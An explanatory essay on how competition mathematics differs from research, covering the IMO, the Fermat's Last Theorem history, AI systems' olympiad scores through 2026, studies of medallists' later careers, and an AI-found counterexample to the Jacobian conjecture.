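# The gap between competition problem solving and research mathematics

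## How does research mathematics differ from a competition?

Competition mathematics and research mathematics both consist largely of proving things, but they are different kinds of work. The people who set a competition problem already know a short solution, and contestants have a few hours to find one with standard tools. Research mathematicians try to answer questions that nobody has answered. They often choose these questions themselves, may spend years on one, and sometimes discover that the statement they hoped to prove is false. The comparison used to matter mainly to teachers and to students choosing a career. It drew wider attention in July 2025, when AI systems first reached a gold-medal score at the leading contest for school students and people disagreed about what this meant for research.

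### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries. According to the IMO, more than 110 now take part, each with up to six contestants who are under 20 and have not started university. On each of two consecutive days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, an average of an hour and a half per problem. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), all at secondary-school level. Contestants must write out a complete proof, not just a correct answer. Each problem is worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. About half the contestants win medals, and in most years only a handful out of more than 600 score 42.

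Under the IMO's *Regulations*, countries propose problems that no other competition has used and send a solution with each. A committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and the team leaders, sitting as a jury, pick the final six. Contestants may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, tables or calculators.

The first problem ever set is short enough to work in full. Contestants had to prove that the fraction (21n+4)/(14n+3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n, meaning that its top and bottom never share a factor greater than 1. For n = 1, 2 and 3 the fraction is 25/17, 46/31 and 67/45, and indeed nothing cancels, but no amount of trying cases will cover every n. Scholes (1998), in *IMO 1959*, gives a solution of one line:

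3(14n+3) − 2(21n+4) = 1

This is a proof because any positive whole number d that divides both 14n+3 and 21n+4 also divides 3(14n+3) = 42n+9 and 2(21n+4) = 42n+8. It must then divide their difference, which is 1 for every n, so d is 1 and the fraction cannot be reduced. Lacker (2020), in *1959 problem 1*, called this the easiest IMO problem of all time, after spending longer looking up how a piece of software defines "coprime" than solving it.

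Final problems today are far harder. The last problem of 2026, printed in Chen (2026), *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, also concerns common factors. It describes a sequence of whole numbers in which each new term is the smallest number above the previous one that shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. Starting from 15, the sequence runs 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, and then the same eight numbers repeat but 30 higher, beginning 45, 48, 50. Contestants had to prove that a repetition of this kind always occurs. The problem takes a minute to understand, but its statement gives no hint of where to begin. The British team came equal eighth of 117 countries that year, and all six members solved the first problem completely. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) shows that five of the six scored 0 or 1 out of 7 on the last problem.

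### The research cycle

Research usually begins before there is a problem to solve. A mathematician finds a question and sharpens it into a conjecture, a precise statement that seems true but has no proof. The mathematician then learns what others already know, tries, fails and reformulates, and may or may not end up with a proof. Any proof has to be written up so that other people can check it. They may then use it in their own work, which raises new questions. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) draw this process as a cycle in *First Proof Second Batch*, a report on tests of AI systems with unpublished research problems. They consider discovering good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving the conjectures.

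Khovanova and Stanley (2009), in *Problem Solving and Research*, an essay for students who enjoy competitions, give examples of where research questions come from. A result for n = 3 suggests asking about every n. Someone notices that most terms of a sequence end in 9 and wonders why. A formula from one seminar resembles a formula from another. But they warn against random generalisations of random problems. Someone who has just solved the 1959 problem could ask which other fractions of the form (an+b)/(cn+d) are always in lowest terms. That is a good question, but the answer would probably matter to almost nobody. Telling such questions from fruitful ones takes mathematical taste, a judgement about which questions are worth asking and which results matter.

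The later stages are easiest to follow in a famous case, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This claim from the seventeenth century is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. The British mathematician Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s after eight years of work in secrecy. His proof drew on many of the greatest ideas of the previous four decades, according to Singh in *The Wolfskehl Prize*. Wiles proved the theorem indirectly. Other mathematicians had shown that it would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a class of cubic equations, and Wiles proved enough of that conjecture to establish the theorem.

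Research mathematicians spend much of their time stuck. According to the blog Math with Bad Drawings (2017), Wiles said that even after a mathematician has absorbed everything about a problem, including all the techniques people use on it, the problem usually needs something else. He said the mathematician then has to stop, let the mind relax, and start again the next day or week.

After Wiles announced the proof, colleagues found a gap in it that took him about a year to close, according to the American Mathematical Society's *Andrew J. Wiles*. The academy in Göttingen that held a prize for the theorem then required two years of verification before paying. In 1998, Miles Reid said in the *Oration for Andrew Wiles* that the work had opened up whole new areas of number theory. Many mathematicians value that more than the theorem itself, which has few consequences.

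### The differences one by one

In a talk to contestants at the 2001 IMO in Washington, Andrew Wiles named two principal differences between competitions and research mathematics, scale and novelty. Contestants compete against the clock and one another, while researchers have time on their side and need the stamina to go "from a sprint to a marathon". The novelty is that in research "you don't know for sure what you are trying to prove", or even whether it is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute's page *2001 IMO address by Andrew Wiles* records the occasion, and the LessWrong post *What advice would you give to young people starting out in math* quotes the passage.

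A contestant who must prove a statement can assume it is true, and so can treat every failed attempt as a reason to try another route. For a researcher, a failed attempt may mean that the method is weak or that the statement is false, so researchers also have to look for counterexamples. Khovanova and Stanley advise former contestants to start valuing negative answers, because a counterexample or a failed idea eliminates possibilities.

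Contestants also know that a short solution exists, so they can rule out any approach that would need fifty pages or a theory they have never met. Researchers have no such assurance. A true statement may have only long proofs, or proofs that need concepts nobody has yet invented, and a mathematician may work for years without learning which.

A contestant has only a pen and school mathematics, while a researcher may use libraries, computers, colleagues and every published theorem. But using these resources takes a lot of background knowledge. Kevin Buzzard, now a professor at Imperial College London, recalled arriving in Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there"; Emily Riehl quotes the remark in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* (2025). Gowers (2011),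 in *How do IMO Problems Compare with Research Problems?*, argues that more fundamental differences remain even when the subject matter is the same. His examples come from Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that must appear in any large enough structure and has supplied both olympiad and research problems.

Riehl contrasts nine hours for a competition with nine years for research. Over that longer period, a researcher can put a problem aside, work on several at once, and return to the first with a method learned from another. Research has no set deadline, so someone has to decide whether to continue with a problem that remains unsolved after two years.

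At the IMO, a jury chooses the questions. A researcher may also take a question from someone else. A posed research problem is a precise statement from research that one person hands to another. It is an open problem if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has solved it. Solving open problems is a respectable career, and Khovanova and Stanley suggest that one might regard Wiles as the ultimate problem solver. But they also list other kinds of work: building new structures, improving the language of a field, explaining why two distant results resemble each other, and proposing directions. The Langlands programme, a web of conjectures linking number theory with other fields, has generated a great deal of research while remaining incomplete. Theory building is the creation of programmes like this, and of definitions and frameworks, as distinct from the proof of a given statement. No examination includes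 it, and the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy thought that none could. He argued that the only test of originality in mathematics is original work, which nobody can do under examination conditions, so a hard examination "necessarily degenerates into a kind of game".

Finally, competitions and research differ in who decides that the work is finished and correct. At the IMO, graders follow a marking scheme approved by the jury, agree each score with the contestant's team leader, and finish within days. In research, the author decides when to stop, and colleagues check the work, which may take them months, and they may miss errors. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) observes that even the best journals contain papers that are wrong.

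One remedy is the formal proof, which is written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Mathematicians mostly use Lean for this, and their main shared library of Lean definitions and theorems is mathlib. If the code states the problem faithfully and the checker accepts it, He explains, the theorem is correct. The check does not show whether the theorem was worth proving.

### AI systems at the olympiad

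The first strong AI result at the IMO, in 2024, relied partly on Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two of the company's systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others. They solved four problems, including the hardest that year, which only five of 609 contestants had solved, but neither of the two combinatorics problems.

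A year later, the problems no longer had to be translated. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 points. Gemini is a language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write an argument in ordinary words. It worked from the official problem statements within the contest's time limit, and IMO graders marked its proofs. An OpenAI model solved the same five problems. Both failed on the sixth, for which only six of 630 contestants had earned full marks, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* concluded that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already do and the sixth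 was much harder than any they had ever solved.

The 2026 contest removed that gap. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese technology companies, announced full marks for their AI models in July, and that seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other leading AI models, and each scored 42.

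### What might still stand in the way of research

In July 2025, just after the first gold medals were announced, the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt called the achievement immensely impressive in a statement that Willison reproduced. On whether it meant that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon, he wrote "Obviously not". His reasoning was more careful than that answer suggests. He contrasted an hour and a half per olympiad problem with the months or years that good research takes, and named five obstacles that AI might still face: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and lack of training data. He allowed that some or all of them might fall soon or have fallen already. Sixteen months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the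 hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Context is the text that a model can take into account at one time. An olympiad solution fits easily, but a year of papers, notes and failed attempts may not. Planning means choosing what to try this week to reach a result months away. Engineers try to extend both by running a model as an agent, which works through many steps by itself, using tools and its own earlier output. They may also use a harness, which is software that splits up a task, calls the model many times and checks its work.

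The longer an argument is, the harder it is to get every step right. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and nobody catches them, an argument of 20 steps is correct about 82% of the time, and one of 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

Competitions and research differ in the rewards and data they provide for training models. Developers train models partly by trial and error, which requires a score for each attempt. A marking scheme or a proof checker can score a proof, but nobody has a marking scheme for a promising definition or a well-chosen question. Contest problems with worked solutions have accumulated since 1959. Research leaves behind mostly finished papers, which seldom record failed attempts or why an author dropped one question for another.

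## Do olympiad medallists become good researchers?

The IMO publishes its contestants' scores and mathematicians publish their papers, so researchers can check how well the scores predict research success. Olympiad medallists are far more likely than other mathematicians to do outstanding research, but most never do. The reasons scores predict research success in people may not hold for AI systems.

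### The contestants of 1981 to 2000

The most detailed evidence comes from *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), in which the economists Agarwal and Gaulé looked for signs of a later career in mathematics among all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. They found doctorates in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer-run register of more than 200,000 mathematicians, and took counts of papers and citations up to 2015 from MathSciNet, an index of the research literature. They also noted who had received the honour of an invitation to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians and who had won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious medal in mathematics, which is awarded every four years to up to four mathematicians under 40.

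About 22% of the contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and a third of those did so at one of ten leading universities. About 1% of the contestants spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and 0.2% won a Fields Medal.

Agarwal and Gaulé then asked whether higher scorers did better, allowing for differences between countries and between years. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more publications, 4.3% more citations and a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate. The chance of a Fields Medal was 0.03 percentage points higher for each extra point. Ten extra points would correspond to an increase of 0.3 percentage points, which is more than the average contestant's overall chance of winning one.

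In their paper's appendix, Agarwal and Gaulé report that a point on the third or sixth problem, normally the two hardest, raised the predicted chance of a doctorate by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a point on one of the other four. The margins of error overlap, so the true difference may be smaller.

Even so, the score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations, as Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) note in an earlier version of the paper. One reason is that everyone in the sample had already passed a national selection. Height predicts little about success among professional basketball players for the same reason.

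### Medallists against other mathematicians

High scorers might publish more mathematics only because more of them become mathematicians. To check this, Agarwal and Gaulé repeated the analysis on the thousand or so contestants with a doctorate in mathematics. Each extra point was still associated with about 2% more publications and 4% more citations.

They also compared medallists with mathematicians without an IMO medal, using 89,068 people who completed doctorates between 1990 and 2010. Of these, 145 had won gold and 520 had won silver or bronze. Gold medallists had roughly three times as many publications and seven times as many citations as non-medallists who graduated from the same university in the same year. (These multiples are converted from the study's logarithmic estimates, which add one to every count to include people with no papers.) Silver and bronze medallists were not far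 behind.

The difference was larger for the highest honours. Gold medallists were 7.5 percentage points more likely than their classmates to have spoken at the Congress, when the average was 0.7%. They were also fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading universities, but this figure is uncertain because only four or five of the 145 gold medallists (about 3%) won one.

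### Does the medal itself help?

A medal might impress admissions tutors or give a teenager confidence. If so, the medal itself would cause some of the later success, and the score would be weaker evidence of ability.

The medal cut-offs make it possible to test whether a better medal itself advances a career. In 2000, for example, gold required 30 points, so contestants with 29 received silver. Contestants do not know the cut-offs while they work, and a small slip can lose a point, so those who scored 29 and 30 should be much alike except for the colour of their medals. If the better medal helps, the chance of a doctorate should jump between 29 and 30 instead of rising smoothly with the score. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Agarwal and Gaulé combined the gold, silver and bronze cut-offs and looked at contestants within eight to ten points of a cut-off.

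There was no detectable jump in outcomes at the medal cut-offs. Crossing a cut-off raised the estimated chance of a doctorate by 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 6. The estimate for publications was also close to zero, with a range of about 14% either way. A large benefit from a better medal is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. The estimate for the gold cut-off alone has a standard error of 16 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. At the bronze cut-off, people who just won a medal were 11 points less likely to take a doctorate than those who just missed one. It is hard to see why a medal would do that, and one odd result among a dozen estimates may well be chance.

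Contestants on both sides of a cut-off had trained for the IMO and competed in it, so comparing them cannot show whether training or competing made them better mathematicians.

### The same score in different countries

Agarwal and Gaulé found that contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. They read these percentages directly off a logarithmic scale. An exact conversion gives smaller but still large gaps of about 29% and 43%.

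Much of the gap in research output between IMO contestants from low-income and rich countries arises before they begin research. Contestants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics, a difference that Agarwal and Gaulé equate to scoring 15 points fewer at the IMO. Among those who did take a doctorate, the gap in output was smaller and statistically uncertain. Contestants from low-income countries went abroad for doctorates about as often as those from rich countries, but far fewer took one at home. Weak universities at home are one likely cause and better-paid work outside mathematics may be another, but the data cannot show how much each contributes.

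### The other science olympiads

The same economists and a colleague later extended the question to five school olympiads, in mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaulé and Jiang (2024) listed 37,244 people who had taken part between 1959 and 2022, then looked for their names among the winners of about 125 scientific prizes from 2010 to 2023.

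Former olympiad contestants won 107 of 2,124 awards, or 5%. IMO contestants won 82% of those 107, including 11 prizes outside mathematics. Chemistry contestants won one prize and biology contestants won none. One in 56 IMO gold medallists won a major prize, compared with one in 147 silver medallists and one in 862 undergraduates at Caltech, the most successful university. IMO gold medallists won prizes at about 70 times the rate of undergraduates from ten leading universities.

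A 2025 version has higher figures. Agarwal and colleagues report that olympiad medallists win 10% of the most prestigious science prizes, and that 3 in 100 IMO gold medallists win a major one, 60 times the rate for MIT graduates.

The university comparison probably exaggerates the difference because, at least in the 2024 version, the undergraduates include students of every subject, many of whom were never going to compete for a science prize. The earlier comparison between people with mathematics doctorates from the same university is fairer, and medallists still do much better in it. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the Fields Medal's age limit of 40 may favour people who show promise early, as school contests do.

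### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Figures like "70 times" invite conclusions that they do not support. Imagine 100,000 people with a talent for mathematics, of whom 1,000 won gold medals as teenagers and 100 later did top research:

| | People | Did top research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medallists | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 80 | 0.08% |

Gold medallists in this example are about 25 times as likely as the others to do top research, but 98% of them do not, and 80% of top researchers never won gold. These figures are consistent because top research is rare and few people win gold.

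On the 2024 figures, one in every 56 IMO gold medallists has won a major prize. Most prizewinners were not olympiad contestants. Even in mathematics, people who had competed at the IMO won only 12.6% of the prizes, though some of the other winners were at school when few countries took part.

The Fields Medal is an exception. Former IMO medallists won 14 of the 26 awarded from 1994 to 2018, a narrow majority. According to the IMO (2026), two of the four winners in 2026 were former contestants, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, both gold medallists.

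### What the correlation leaves out

To get through the several rounds of selection for the IMO, a teenager usually needs talent, an interest in mathematics, the patience to practise for years, and a school or country that runs contests. Any of these could also help in a research career, so the correlation between IMO results and later research success does not show that problem-solving skill is the cause.

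Coaching also affects scores. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2026) ran a randomised trial with 620 students nominated by national olympiad organisations in 44 countries. They offered some students an 18-week online course in combinatorics and gave the rest equivalent material to study alone. Among the 39 students who went on to the next IMO, those offered the course scored 2.8 points higher in combinatorics than the others, who averaged about 6, but did no better in algebra, geometry or number theory. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few contestants, but the pattern is consistent with coaching mainly improving the topic coached.

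In the same trial, about half of the students with a place on the course hardly took part, and only 15% stayed fully engaged to the end, even though they were among the best in their countries and could win $500. Age, family background, earlier test scores and other characteristics explained less than a tenth of the variation in engagement. Agarwal and Gaulé suggest that the IMO may select for persistence as much as for ability.

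The economist Calaway found that mathematics teachers who organise clubs and competitions make students more likely to win honours, attend selective universities and enter scientific and technical careers. This makes it harder to treat a medal as a measure of a fixed trait in the student.

Data on olympiad contestants leave out many potential mathematicians. Only about 10% of contestants in 2018 were women. The IMF's *The Talent Equation* (2025) counts three IMO gold medallists from all of Africa, compared with 86 from Romania. Some people dislike competing, and others discover mathematics at university. Agarwal and Gaulé say that nobody needs a good contest record to become a successful mathematician.

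The data also don't capture everything that medallists achieve. A medallist who founded a company or did important work in secret would count as having produced no mathematics. Agarwal and Gaulé searched online for the current jobs of all 2,272 medallists in their sample and found 24% in academic mathematics, 13% in other academic fields and 18% in industry. They found no profile for the other 46%. Career choices may also have changed since 2000. In *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up*, the blogger xquant finds that the proportion of gold medallists taking doctorates has fallen by about 1 percent a year over 15 years, and guesses that technology and finance have become more attractive.

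Papers, citations and prizes are rough measures of research. They do not distinguish mathematicians who prove other people's conjectures from those who pose new questions, so they cannot show whether contest success predicts mathematical taste or theory building.

### What mathematicians say about contests

Many mathematicians, including some who excelled at contests, have warned that contests give a misleading picture of mathematics. Timothy Gowers, an IMO gold medallist and Fields Medallist, writes in *Mathematics: A Very Short Introduction* that the most profound contributions often come from tortoises, not hares. Terence Tao, who won IMO gold at 13 and later a Fields Medal, agrees with him in *Does one have to be a genius to do maths?*. Israel Gelfand, a leading Soviet mathematician, said, "You have to be fast only to catch fleas." William Thurston, another Fields Medallist, compared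 contests to spelling bees in his essay *Mathematical Education*. He argued that good spelling has some connection with good writing, but a champion speller may have no talent as a writer, and some good writers cannot spell.

These warnings are compatible with the figures. A correlation describes an average, so one slow, deep thinker who did badly in contests is not evidence against it. The mathematicians are mostly concerned with people whom contests discourage and with medallists who expect research to be like competitions.

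Evan Chen, who writes teaching material for olympiad students, objects to how people use the slogan that olympiads are very different from research. He writes, "It's true. And I wish people would stop saying it." Nobody tells a table-tennis champion that table tennis is not tennis, because nobody thinks a table-tennis player ought to be good at tennis. He argues that people say the equivalent to IMO medallists because researchers have claimed the word "mathematics" for their own activity, which makes contests look like mere preparation for it. Medallists who go into software or finance may then conclude that they were never good at mathematics. Chen thinks contests are worthwhile in themselves, for the friends students make and for the experience of working hard at something they may fail at.

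After readers responded, Chen conceded that the slogan helps students whose parents steer them away from mathematics because of low contest scores. One reader complained that olympiad circles are snobbish in their own way, and undervalue teaching, communication and anything else that is not a hard technical problem.

Among people with doctorates, those who scored higher in contests publish more, which counts against Chen on one point. He thinks both sides agree that contests and research are "not so correlated", but two very different activities can still draw on the same talents. He also suggests that many former contestants drift into research because it is also called mathematics. That could explain why so many take doctorates, but not why the higher scorers among those who do publish more.

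### From people to machines

All of this evidence is about people. A 17-year-old who scores 35 at the IMO has usually done no research. The score predicts what that person will do 15 years later because it is a sign of wider traits, such as learning difficult material quickly, enjoying mathematics and persisting with a problem. In people these traits often go together, so nine hours of problems can identify many of those who have them. The student then spends years at university acquiring knowledge and judgement that no contest tests.

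Simple arithmetic shows how the inference can fail. Suppose that a contest score is the sum of general mathematical ability and preparation for the contest, and that only general ability matters in research. If preparation adds between 8 and 12 points for every teenager at the IMO, then general ability contributed between 23 and 27 points to a score of 35, so the score is good evidence of that ability. But developers can train an AI system on far more contest problems than any teenager could attempt. If that training could add anywhere from 0 to 35 points, general ability could also account for anywhere from 0 to 35 points of the same score, which is then almost no evidence of it. The combinatorics trial suggests that preparation can be this specific even in people.

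Machines may also combine abilities in ways that people do not. A supervisor can assume that a doctoral student with an IMO gold medal will remember last month's failed attempts and can learn a new field over a summer. Solving six olympiad problems does not show that an AI system can do either. But a system that has absorbed much of the published literature could be more useful in research than its contest score suggests. The figures for human medallists therefore do not show whether an AI system with a gold-medal score would be a good researcher.

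A correlation between contest scores and research results among AI systems would be hard to interpret, because newer systems tend to be better at almost everything. Both would rise together over time even if the two skills had little to do with each other. The IMO is also no longer much use for ranking the best systems, since several of them got full marks in 2026.

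## Does research break down into competition-sized problems?

A trained reader can follow a written proof of any length one step at a time, which suggests a direct route from competitions to research. If a long proof is a chain of short arguments, an AI system that reliably finds short arguments can produce long proofs by linking them. Research would then require more steps than an olympiad problem but no other kind of ability.

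### The argument for chaining

People made this argument before any AI system had won an olympiad medal. In May 2023, the user azsantosk posted *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* on LessWrong. One commenter replied that in some areas of mathematics, research problems are often easier than the harder IMO problems. The commenter argued that someone who knows many published results can get quite far by combining them in fairly straightforward ways, especially in fields where the literature takes so long to read that no one person knows much of it.

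Another commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano judging from the replies, estimated that the hardest research problems take 100 to 1,000 times as long as IMO problems. At an hour and a half per olympiad problem, that is one to nine months of full-time work. The commenter expected that 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, or equally large algorithmic improvements, would take AI from IMO gold to research that transforms the economy, if developers also put comparable effort into training data and feedback.

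A former member of the South Korean IMO team objected that a researcher has to "prove or disprove" a statement. A respondent said this only doubles the work, because a machine can attempt both at once, but conceded that much of research does not consist of proving or disproving anything.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose a proof needs 40 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, the whole proof is right with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Now suppose a checker detects every wrong step and the system gets a second, independent try at it. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The whole proof is then right with probability 0.9975⁴⁰, or about 90%.

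The same calculation for other systems gives these chances of completing all 40 steps:

| Success rate per try | No checking | Checking, two tries | Checking, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.01% | 20% | 73% |
| 95% | 13% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 67% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A mediocre system with three checked tries at each step succeeds more often than an excellent system without checking. Halving the middle system's error rate to 2.5% would be a considerable gain in skill, but it would raise the chance of success without checking only from 13% to 36%. But the checker has to be good. If it misses one error in five, the 90% in the middle row drops to 62%.

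In July 2026 Kevin Buzzard still thought that AI could not write a delicate 150-page proof. He told Roytburg (2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*) that such a proof needs hundreds of steps and that language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. Roytburg suggested that proof checking in Lean might remove this obstacle. In November 2026 Alpöge released the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

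The figures for repeated tries assume that a second try is independent of the first, but a model that has just made a mistake may well repeat it. If only half of its second tries succeed, the 90% falls to 36%. In the worst case, the model does 38 of the steps perfectly and can never do the other two. Its average is still 95%, but it will not finish the proof however often it tries. A step may also be false as stated, in which case nobody can prove it.

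The essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* discusses projects in which every part must succeed, such as a proof that relies on several intermediate results, or lemmas. It describes working from the easiest part to the hardest as tempting but naive. Someone who has proved 38 of 40 lemmas may have left all the real difficulty until last.

### Finding the chain: from Frey to Wiles

The main objection to the chaining argument is that it takes the list of steps as given, when finding that list is much of the research. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal proof, makes a related distinction between success on benchmark theorems and success on open research questions, treating them as different achievements rather than successive levels of one scale.

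The history of Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates the objection. Someone in 1980 trying to divide the theorem into tasks for a team of brilliant problem solvers could easily have stated one task, reducing the theorem to the exponent 4, which Fermat had handled himself, and the odd primes. The reduction works because xᵏᵖ = (xᵏ)ᵖ, so if no positive whole numbers satisfy the equation for an exponent p, none satisfy it for a multiple of p. A competition could set this reduction as a warm-up problem.

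The next link came from the German mathematician Gerhard Frey in 1984. Suppose that the theorem is false, so that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive whole numbers a, b and c and some prime p of at least 5. Frey used these numbers to write down an elliptic curve:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

The right-hand side is zero when x is 0, aᵖ or −bᵖ. The distances between these values are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. All three are perfect pth powers, which would be an extraordinary coincidence.

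Frey argued that such a strange curve could not be modular. An elliptic curve is modular if its numbers of solutions in remainder arithmetic match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Following ideas of Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura from the 1950s, many number theorists believed that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. If they were right, neither Frey's curve nor the solution to Fermat's equation could exist.

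Nobody could have set this link as a problem in advance, because Fermat's equation has no visible connection with elliptic curves, and asking someone to build a curve that contradicts the modularity conjecture would already give them Frey's idea. (Yves Hellegouarch had earlier attached the same kind of curve to Fermat's equation, but without linking it to modularity.) Once the curve is written down, a school student can check the three distances.

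Frey had not fully proved that the curve could not be modular. In 1985 the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre worked out a precise statement that would complete the argument. Nobody could have assigned this work as a competition problem either, because its result was the statement to be proved. Kenneth Ribet, an American number theorist, then had an exact statement to prove and knew what would follow from it, and he proved it in 1986. By Ribet's theorem, if Frey's curve were modular, there would be a particular type of modular form (weight 2 and level 2). A standard calculation, which is a reasonable exercise for a graduate student, shows that there is none.

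This left Wiles with a clear goal, to prove that every elliptic curve in a class that includes Frey's is modular, but no list of steps for reaching it. He had to find a plan, which was to show that two algebraic objects, one built from symmetries of equations and the other from modular forms, are the same. The first version of his proof had a gap, which he and his former student Richard Taylor closed with an argument that relies on specially chosen prime numbers, now known as Taylor–Wiles primes.

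These primes appear among the milestones in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the computer-checked proof that Claude wrote in about eleven days in August 2026. Claude could work towards them because Taylor and Wiles had published the idea three decades earlier, but nobody could have listed them as a milestone in 1986.

A defender of the chaining argument can answer that a computer could search for the steps too, by proposing many intermediate statements and testing them. But a checker shows only whether a step is correct, not whether it leads towards the theorem. With ten plausible continuations at each of 40 steps, there are 10⁴⁰ possible chains, so a system needs some sense of which are promising. Frey had that sense because he knew enough about two subjects to notice that a solution in one would cause trouble in the other. A machine that knows both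 might notice the same thing. The objection therefore shows that dividing up a problem is a separate ability from solving the pieces, but leaves open whether AI systems have it.

### An open problem with a three-line answer

Some open problems turn out not to need a long chain of steps. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. For example, one such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another undoes it by turning (x, y) into (x − y², y).

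The Jacobian determinant of a map is an expression built from its partial derivatives that measures how much the map magnifies small regions around each point. For the example above, it is 1 everywhere. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places, so it can be undone locally. In 1939 the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked about polynomial maps whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The conjecture is that another polynomial map can always undo such a map as a whole.

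The conjecture is easy to prove with one variable, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero derivative has the form ax + b. With more variables, mathematicians had only partial results. According to Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026), Wang proved it for polynomials of degree at most 2, and Moh proved it for two variables up to degree 100. In 1998 Stephen Smale included the conjecture in a list of 18 problems for the twenty-first century.

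On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables, which he had found with Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with suggesting the problem. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

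y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points.

Checking the three points takes only school arithmetic. At the first point, almost every term vanishes. At the second, xy = −3/2 and u = −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The third point is the second with the signs of x and y reversed. This only reverses the signs of the last two outputs, which are zero, so the outputs stay the same.

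The determinant takes longer by hand because it involves nine partial derivatives, but computer algebra software finds it at once. Gao explains why it is constant. The map is a series of simpler maps applied one after another, so their determinants multiply. With γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z, the maps before the last together contribute 2γ³x³ and the last contributes 1/(γx)³, so the product is 2. The order in which Alpöge lists the outputs changes the sign, making the determinant −2.

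*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the result in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, and is dated the day after the announcement. The two-variable case remains open.

This was a famous open problem, but the answer was as short as an olympiad solution and easier to mark. Opinions differed on how hard it was to find. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that it was exactly the kind of thing he would expect AI to do, because there are many polynomials to check and machines can check more of them than people can.

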